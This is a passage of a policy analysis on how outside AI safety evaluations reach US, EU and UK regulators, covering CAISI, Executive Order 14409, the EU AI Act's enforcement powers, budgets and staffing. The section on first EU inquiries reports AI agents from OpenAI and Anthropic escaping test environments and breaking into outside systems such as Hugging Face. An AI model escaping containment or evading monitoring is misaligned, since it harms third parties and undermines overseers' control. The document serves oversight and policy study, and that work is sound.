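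Under the new agreements, companies supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Few of those results are public. NIST's list of the centre's work includes five entries on Chinese models or groups of models since September 2025. For American models, it includes a joint pre-release test with UK AISI from when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

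Later in May, the Commerce Department deleted its web page about the new agreements without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* notes that several federal officials had publicly questioned pre-release access because foreign spies might target it. The worry is reasonable, because a government office with access to unreleased models from five rival companies would be an attractive target, but deleting a public announcement does little to protect the models.

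These agreements give the centre material for its own tests. As publicly described, they do not require a company to pass on a report from an outside evaluator it has hired.

### Agreements with testers and buyers

CAISI can also make agreements with evaluators, which is the most direct way for outside work to reach it. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, signed a research agreement with the centre in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the first subject, FedScoop reports, and Scale wrote 600 questions about chemistry with both good and harmful uses. It then tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

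Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of work suits a measurement institute. An agreement like this can improve the government's methods, but the first benchmark took 20 months to produce, which would be far too slow for an urgent finding about a model already on sale.

The centre has a similar agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without copying it. Such software might let an evaluator run secret questions on a secret model without either side revealing its secret to the other. If it worked well enough, it would remove one of developers' main reasons for limiting access.

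A third agreement, with the General Services Administration, the federal procurement agency, covers evaluations for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try AI tools. Buyers can respond to a bad result by not buying, and NIST's cryptography programme is enforced the same way. But the agreement is between two agencies, and it is not known to require sellers to submit an outside tester's report.

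### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of advanced models that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director.
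2. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks.

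The review therefore comes before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order also prohibits using this section to require a licence or permit for new models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the scheme voluntary in form but institutionally significant because it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious, warning that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money.

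The tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not reach the order's threshold. A finding about biological or chemical dangers would still have to go to CAISI, because its own mandate includes them.

### The August framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Stanciuc that the agencies had finished on time. But Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies reviewed a "current draft" at the White House on 4 August. Forlini could not establish whether that draft was final.

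The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public knows it mainly through people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models as close to launch as possible. Several officials, rather than one agency, run the review, while the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on use by the company's staff.

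Limits on how staff use new models would matter because companies often use them internally before release. But a review that starts just before launch comes after most of that use and leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

The framework appears to leave out models whose weights are public, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. CAISI can still test those models without anyone's permission once the weights are released. Nolan also reports an argument that the omission could hurt companies that make open models, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

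Critics with opposing views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Thierer's description overstates the framework as written, because a company can decline to join. But the government had already used another way to stop a release. In June, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its director had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, but Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence. The Commerce Department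 formally made the decision, though senior White House officials, business leaders and the Treasury Secretary appear to have influenced it more than the evaluations did.

A finding sent to CAISI could, in principle, contribute to a decision to stop a release. The centre would not control whether anyone used the finding, and the developer might have no published standard to contest it against.

### Where an outside tester's findings could go

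| Route | What an outsider can contribute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A report sent to CAISSI unasked | Any finding that the evaluator's contract allows it to share | CAISSI has no duty to read or answer it |
| A research agreement with CAISSI | Tests, tools and results | The centre must agree, and the work can take years |
| Public comments on NIST guidance | Evidence about test methods | Unsuitable for urgent or secret findings |
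| The order's cybersecurity clearinghouse | Flaws in ordinary software, including flaws that an AI model found | Its job is fixing software, not judging models |
| The NSA's classified tests | Nothing that the order provides for | Officials may share results with researchers, but the order sets out no way for researchers to submit theirs |
| The August review | Perhaps a report that the developer attaches | The text is secret |

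The Treasury-led clearinghouse in the table is unrelated to the one the Federation of American Scientists proposed for auditors. If a model being tested found a real flaw in hospital software, for example, the evaluator could report it to the Treasury's clearinghouse, whose staff could confirm the flaw and help distribute a fix. If the evaluator also concluded that the model was dangerous because it could find such flaws so easily, the evaluator would have to report that conclusion elsewhere.

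NIST discussed a more formal system at a workshop in May 2026. Its slides, published as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from incident reporting, defined as formal notification to a designated government body. No federal law designates such a body for frontier AI. NIST planned to use the workshop for future guidelines, which could specify what evaluators should report but could not require anyone to report it.

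In the earlier invented case, a model broke into 17% of simulated networks. CAISI could repeat that test if the developer agreed, then tell the NSA the result. The NSA's director might decide that the model was a covered frontier model and ask for access. Because the tests and the threshold are classified, the evaluator might never learn whether its finding made any difference or whether a government test contradicted it, and so might miss feedback it could use to improve its methods.

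### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

Under the order, the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered model, and its director decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Treasury and CISA share the work on the tests, and the NSA's director must consult other officials, but all of them are in the executive branch and few have comparable technical staff.

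A report could wrongly place a model below a threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the threshold is 50 successes on 100 hacking tasks, and a model succeeds on 47. If ten of the tasks it failed were broken, it actually succeeded on 47 of the 90 that worked, or 52%, which is above the 50% threshold. The joint exercises between national institutes found faults of this kind only because people from several laboratories examined the transcripts.

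There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Publishing them could leak answers and attack methods, and a public threshold would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wants CAISI to publish more, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign theft of American technology was a real risk.

The same agency does not have to do both jobs. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

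The proposal deals well with influence from developers but less well with influence from government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and the research centres would depend on that department for their contracts. An assessor sponsored by the Energy Department would be one step further from the Defense Department. The proposal gives private evaluators such as METR no way to take part, though a research centre could read their reports and use them to check the classified tests.

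The Federation's second recommendation, that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, is easier to adopt because the criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack a network. A hospital group or a bank could use them to see whether it qualifies for early access.

### Money and staff

According to Transformer, Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre, which also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan adds $5 million this year, bringing the total to $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the budget as $10 million a year, while the sponsors of the Great American AI Act gave it as $15 million. The sponsors called the whole amount an appropriation, but $5 million of it comes from the loan.

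The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain disagree. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both comparisons imply a similar British budget.

The centre could afford to check outside reports only by doing less of something else. Fully checking 24 reports a year would take about 12 specialists, on the assumptions used earlier for a receiving body. If each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $3.6 million before computing costs, or 24% of this year's funding and 36% of the permanent appropriation.

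The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House Science Committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, a third more than it has this year. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The Great American AI Act draft includes $100 million, but neither proposal is law.

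Staff losses and unstable leadership are probably more urgent problems for the centre than money. Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington, and in July they included Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models with human feedback, but the centre has since lost staff. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since led both the centre and NIST.

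Changes like these would make developers and evaluators more cautious about sharing secrets. They can rely less on a promise about how the centre will handle a report if the person who made it may be gone in three months.

### What stopped in June, and what continued

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", but NIST's website shows that it had not stopped entirely.

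| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The press reports the pause |
| 17 July | NIST releases the assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| After 14 August | NIST lists work on GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model |
| After the September renaming | NIST publishes practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users |

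The pause on reports about Chinese models therefore lasted little more than five weeks after it became public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, but the NIST page for GLM-5.2 gives the report's release date as 17 July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier, and its abilities in cyber operations similar to those of one released about four months earlier.

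Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate". It is hard to see a security reason for withholding such results, since anyone can question an open Chinese model about politics and publish the answers.

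The other gap is in public reporting on American models. NIST lists no public assessment of an unreleased American frontier model since the centre became CAISI in 2025, so the June pause may have prevented future reports more than it ended a regular series. Developers' documents do not fill the gap. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their summer models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The public cannot tell whether CAISI found less or the companies disclosed less of what it found.

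CAISSI can still publish technical work, but someone above it can decide which subjects it publishes on. In June, Budd, a member of the president's party, sent a letter asking the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", so support for publishing the centre's work is not limited to the opposition.

### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

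The White House had been building its own AI organisation that autumn. On 29 September it announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force will carry out the accord, which six frontier developers joined. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

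Such an organisation could also receive evaluators' findings. But its members would be the companies being evaluated, and the administration has not said how it will check that they follow the accord. An evaluator with damaging findings about a member would have little reason to send them there instead of to CAISSI.

Critics of the informal reporting line fear that officials will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. Still, the fear is reasonable, because the White House has removed a director, and the administration has paused reports and made an important decision about Anthropic's models with little regard to the centre's tests. These events also suggest a somewhat different danger, that officials may ignore or withhold findings because doing so is easier than rewriting them.

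Others hope that closer ties will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this, since UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judged the institute more influential across government than its American counterpart. An evaluator with an urgent finding might well prefer a centre that can reach the president's staff the same day.

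The hope for a larger budget is weaker, because the White House can request one but Congress has to provide the money. Members of Congress have already complained about the centre's silence. Lori Trahan argued in August that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Lawmakers who agree with her may hesitate to fund an office whose findings go first to the White House.

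Reporting directly to the White House would do less harm if it followed a formal procedure. The centre's staff could record what they sent and when, and publish their technical conclusions on a fixed date whether or not the White House agreed. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a firmer legal basis, and Transformer expects this would offer some protection from political influence. The centre would also need an explicit right to publish, because even with a permanent place in law it could still be ordered to keep its reports private.

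## What can the European Union's AI Office do?

The European Commission's AI Office has most of the legal powers that the US government's AI testing centre lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and fine companies that refuse. But EU law does not require outside evaluators to send the Office anything. Most outside findings reach it through the developer, under a voluntary code.

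### How an outside test reaches the AI Office

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The developer's own staff can do the evaluation.

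The duty to use outsiders comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted as one way to comply with Article 55. A company that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. An online summary, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the two exceptions:

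- The model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code. Benchmark scores are part of the comparison.
- The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the code it must have searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and it must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A more capable flagship model should not qualify, because it would score higher on tests of dangerous abilities. But if both models score near the top of an old benchmark, they will look equally safe on it even if one is much more dangerous. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do this work.

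The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report sets out the developer's risk assessment and its reasons for releasing the model. It must include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why the developer chose those evaluators, or justify having none. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version on release day and the full report up to 15 working days later. For its most capable models, a developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

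This arrangement serves officials better than the Illinois law does. The AI Office gets the Model Report at release and without redactions, unless national security law requires them. However, the developer has to attach the evaluator's own report only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, so a contract could keep part of it out. Officials could still demand the missing part from the developer if they knew it existed. The developer can also start selling the model before anyone reads the Model Report.

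The quality of the attached tests will vary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. One developer's Model Report could therefore rely on an outside evaluator who had three weeks of ordinary customer access, and another's on an outside evaluator who had months with the model's weights.

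Under the code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and ten days for a death. Unlike the Illinois law, the five-day rule covers the theft of model weights even if nobody gets hurt. As in Illinois, the developer, not the evaluator, has to report.

An evaluator has one direct channel to the AI Office, its whistleblower tool. The tool is open to people who work with developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the Office promises to treat their reports as confidential. EU whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees, though it is uncertain how far that would help an American evaluator working in California. The tool takes reports of possible violations of the Act, and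 a dangerous ability is not in itself a violation, so the evaluator would need to explain which duty the developer had broken.

### Who has signed

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for outside testing, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

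Meta must still obey Article 55, but it can choose another way to show that it does. Christoph explains that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. They have no explicit duty to hire an outside evaluator. Officials could ask Meta why it thought its own tests were enough, which may push it towards outside testing, but the Act does not settle whether a company's own tests are enough.

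The code is not legally binding, even on companies that sign it. The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act and considers their commitments under the code when setting the amount. A signatory that stopped using outside evaluators would mainly lose the easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act.

### What the Act lets officials do

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

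| Article | Power | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can send the AI Office a formal alert | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer | A written request that gives its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
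| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint experts to do it | Consultation with the member states' AI Board, and either inadequate information or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | The Commission can require compliance or mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For mitigation, serious concern arising from an Article 92 evaluation |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the developer | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the developer to reply |

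Article 91 applies to the developer, not the evaluator. For example, the AI Office can order a developer to hand over a report that METR wrote for it, but it cannot order METR to hand over its notes. The developer could not refuse by citing its own confidentiality contract. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information gathered so far is insufficient to judge whether the developer complied. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The office can ask for source code and for access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means. Before asking, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.

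Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. An AI Office without good testers could therefore make little use of this power. If a developer offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

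The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while Illinois caps a first fine at $1 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for ignoring a request or refusing access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% or €15 million maximum to those breaches as well.

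### How the scientific panel works

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI and technical auditing among the members' fields. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority, which would be 31 votes if everyone took part. The alert must identify the provider, set out the relevant facts and justify the concern. The panel can also seek information through a member acting as rapporteur if at least a third of the members (20 people) agree.

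The panel may be the best route for an evaluator whose finding does not show a breach of the law. If a model can do something dangerous, the evaluator can give the panel the evidence its contract allows it to share, and the panel can issue an alert based on the danger alone. But getting 31 experts to agree could take weeks, and the AI Office is allowed but not required to use its powers after an alert.

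### What the July rules add

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies much of what the Act left vague. It allows officials to request access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Their access can include every level the developer gives its own employees. A developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

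Officials can also require the developer to switch off logging of their tests to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the questions and prepare its next model for them. No private evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have a comparable set of rights.

In the invented case of the model that broke into simulated networks, the evaluator reported a 9% success rate without results for each network. The AI Office could demand those results under Article 91. If the developer did not have them, officials would have grounds to evaluate the model themselves. They could run it for two hours per attempt instead of 30 minutes, with the developer's logging turned off, and find the 17% rate. CAISI could do the same only if the developer agreed.

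The Commission can appoint outside experts to do such work. It normally chooses them through an open call, which it can also use to build a standing list. It can instead appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months.

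That last test could count against many of the best-qualified evaluators. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI, and the Commission would have to weigh those agreements even if it wanted these organisations to test a Google model. The regulation does not automatically exclude them. A strict reading would leave the Commission with few experts to choose from, in a field that already has too few, but a loose one would let a company's regular evaluator also assess that company for the Commission.

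Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. The Commission may end an appointment if there are serious doubts about the expert's independence or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

The July rules also cover what happens after a test. The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the answer can be no longer than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. An official step such as a request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation or reaching a decision, so several generations of models could be released before a case ends.

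In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must find a risk of serious damage and make a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, which is a much lower standard of proof than a full decision requires. This is probably the AI Office's most useful power against a fast-moving danger. However, the Act provides for the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue in court that banning a model goes beyond procedure.

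### The separate route for high-risk products

The AI Act also regulates finished AI systems according to what they are for. For example, it treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, along with some AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. This part of the Act has its own assessors, and their findings mostly go to national authorities.

For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. Private notified bodies, organised much like those that certify medical devices, assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside certification.

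A notified body must tell its national authority which certificates it has issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn. It must also tell other notified bodies about refusals, which makes it harder for a company to take a rejected product to another body without explaining the refusal. The full technical file normally stays with the provider and the notified body, so officials see the result of every assessment but usually not the evidence, though market surveillance authorities can demand documents.

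None of this applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the same dates.

The two routes can involve the same model. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model and finds that the model ignores some of its safety instructions. National authorities would supervise the tool, and the AI Office would supervise the model. The company can report a suspected breach by the model's developer through a dedicated AI Office channel. If the same developer makes both the model and the tool, the Omnibus generally gives supervision of both to the AI Office, which avoids a referral but adds to the office's work.

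### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and that the three main subjects were independent external testing, security, and monitoring after release. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

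The harder cases concern AI agents that got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI models leave a test environment and interact with RubyGems, a service that distributes software |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 9 October | The scientific panel meets to discuss loss-of-control incidents; the press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
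| November | The Commission asks both companies for more detail |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open within weeks |

Anthropic's case involves a model that reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already volunteered documents about their incidents and that the AI Office found these insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

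No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

The companies disclosed the main incidents themselves, and none of these inquiries began with a report from an accredited tester. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, although Soares found that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report. A system that relies on developers to file reports can miss such an incident. If evaluators had also had a duty to report, officials would have had a second chance to learn about it.

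### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that both companies were testing, so the Act did not apply. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on what the AI Office can do about a model still in testing.

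The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's case could depend largely on whether the models were on sale at the time. The exemption covers testing before release, so it gives little protection for a new test of a model that customers in the EU can already use. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the Commission has a good argument about Sol and a weaker one about the other model.

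The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI meant its models to stay inside, so a court could decide that an accidental escape is not a real-world test, even if the agent breaks into a real company.

OpenAI could also argue that a fine would punish it retroactively, because the May and July incidents came to light or took place before 2 August, when the power to impose fines began. The Commission could answer that a failure to file a report, or to fix weak containment, continued after that date. Under the July rules, the limitation period for continuing conduct starts only when the conduct ends.

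A win for the companies would matter beyond these cases because the most capable models often spend months in internal use before release, or never go on sale. If the exemption covered everything done with them, an evaluator could find that an internal model deceives its overseers, and no EU authority would have clear power to act on the finding. The Commission might still act through the risk assessments for models on the market, but legislators would have to amend the Act to close the gap properly.

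Even if the Commission won, it might not prevent the next escape either. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that restricting a model's sale is one of the Act's strongest tools, but that a company can say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

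### Does the AI Office have enough testers?

Critics of the AI Office most often say that its legal powers exceed its technical capacity. Christoph wrote in May that it was "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". The research group Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In September, The New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

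Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had given Parliament a similar figure in June. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The Commission and its critics therefore agree on the staff numbers but disagree about whether they are enough.

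If a full check takes two specialists three months, as assumed earlier, 24 Model Reports a year would occupy 12 people. If the safety unit has 40 staff and just over half are technical, it has at least 21 technical people. That leaves nine to investigate incidents, read the answers from more than 30 companies, develop test methods and advise on legal cases. The unit could manage this in a quiet year. Two contested investigations at once, against companies with far more engineers, would probably use up all its spare capacity.

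The AI Office can get some extra capacity from outside contractors. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million over three years in a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, covering dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. That is €3 million a year, which would pay for roughly ten specialists at the cost assumed earlier for CAISI, with nothing left for computing. No separate budget for the safety unit appears to be public, so it is hard to judge how much testing the unit could buy in an emergency.

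The Commission has other support too. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying AI systems, has become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps with cyber risks, and Anthropic offered it access to the Mythos model. In July, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The aim is to have the added capacity working by 2027. The plan is sensible, but it suggests that the EU did not have all the testing capacity it needed when its powers began.

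In September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The EU does have most of the legal powers it needs, but its testing is much less ready. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

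Still, the criticism can go too far. The AI Office took part in the international cyber tests described earlier, so its staff have run difficult evaluations of agents. Some delays had legal rather than technical causes. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that before August, the Commission waited months for access to Mythos. Refusing access can now lead to a fine. Much of the work on the escapes is also ordinary investigation, such as comparing a company's logs with its promises, which needs some technical knowledge but no large laboratory.

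The capacity problem is most serious where officials must decide whether a developer's reassuring results are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the means to check claims about computing use and test results. The AI Office could give developers a reason to be careful with every report by repeating the tests behind three Model Reports a year, as long as developers did not know which three. This would take about one and a half full-time staff.

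## How do other countries' bodies compare?

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff but none of the legal powers of the EU's AI Office, whose safety unit has about 40 staff in total. South Korea and China have laws under which developers send safety results to the state. Japan, Singapore and Canada mostly rely on companies to cooperate.

### Britain's institute and its access

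UK AISI reported funding of £66 million a year in 2026 and priority access to public computing power. On the earlier estimate, fully checking 24 outside reports a year would occupy 12 specialists, at most an eighth of the institute's technical staff. Computing power could be a tighter limit than staff. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes a July briefing in which AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

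AISI has no statutory basis. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a 2025 procurement notice, describes it as a directorate of DSIT, then the government's science department. Ministers can reorganise a directorate without asking Parliament, so AISI has little more formal security than its American counterpart, though it has had steadier support. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

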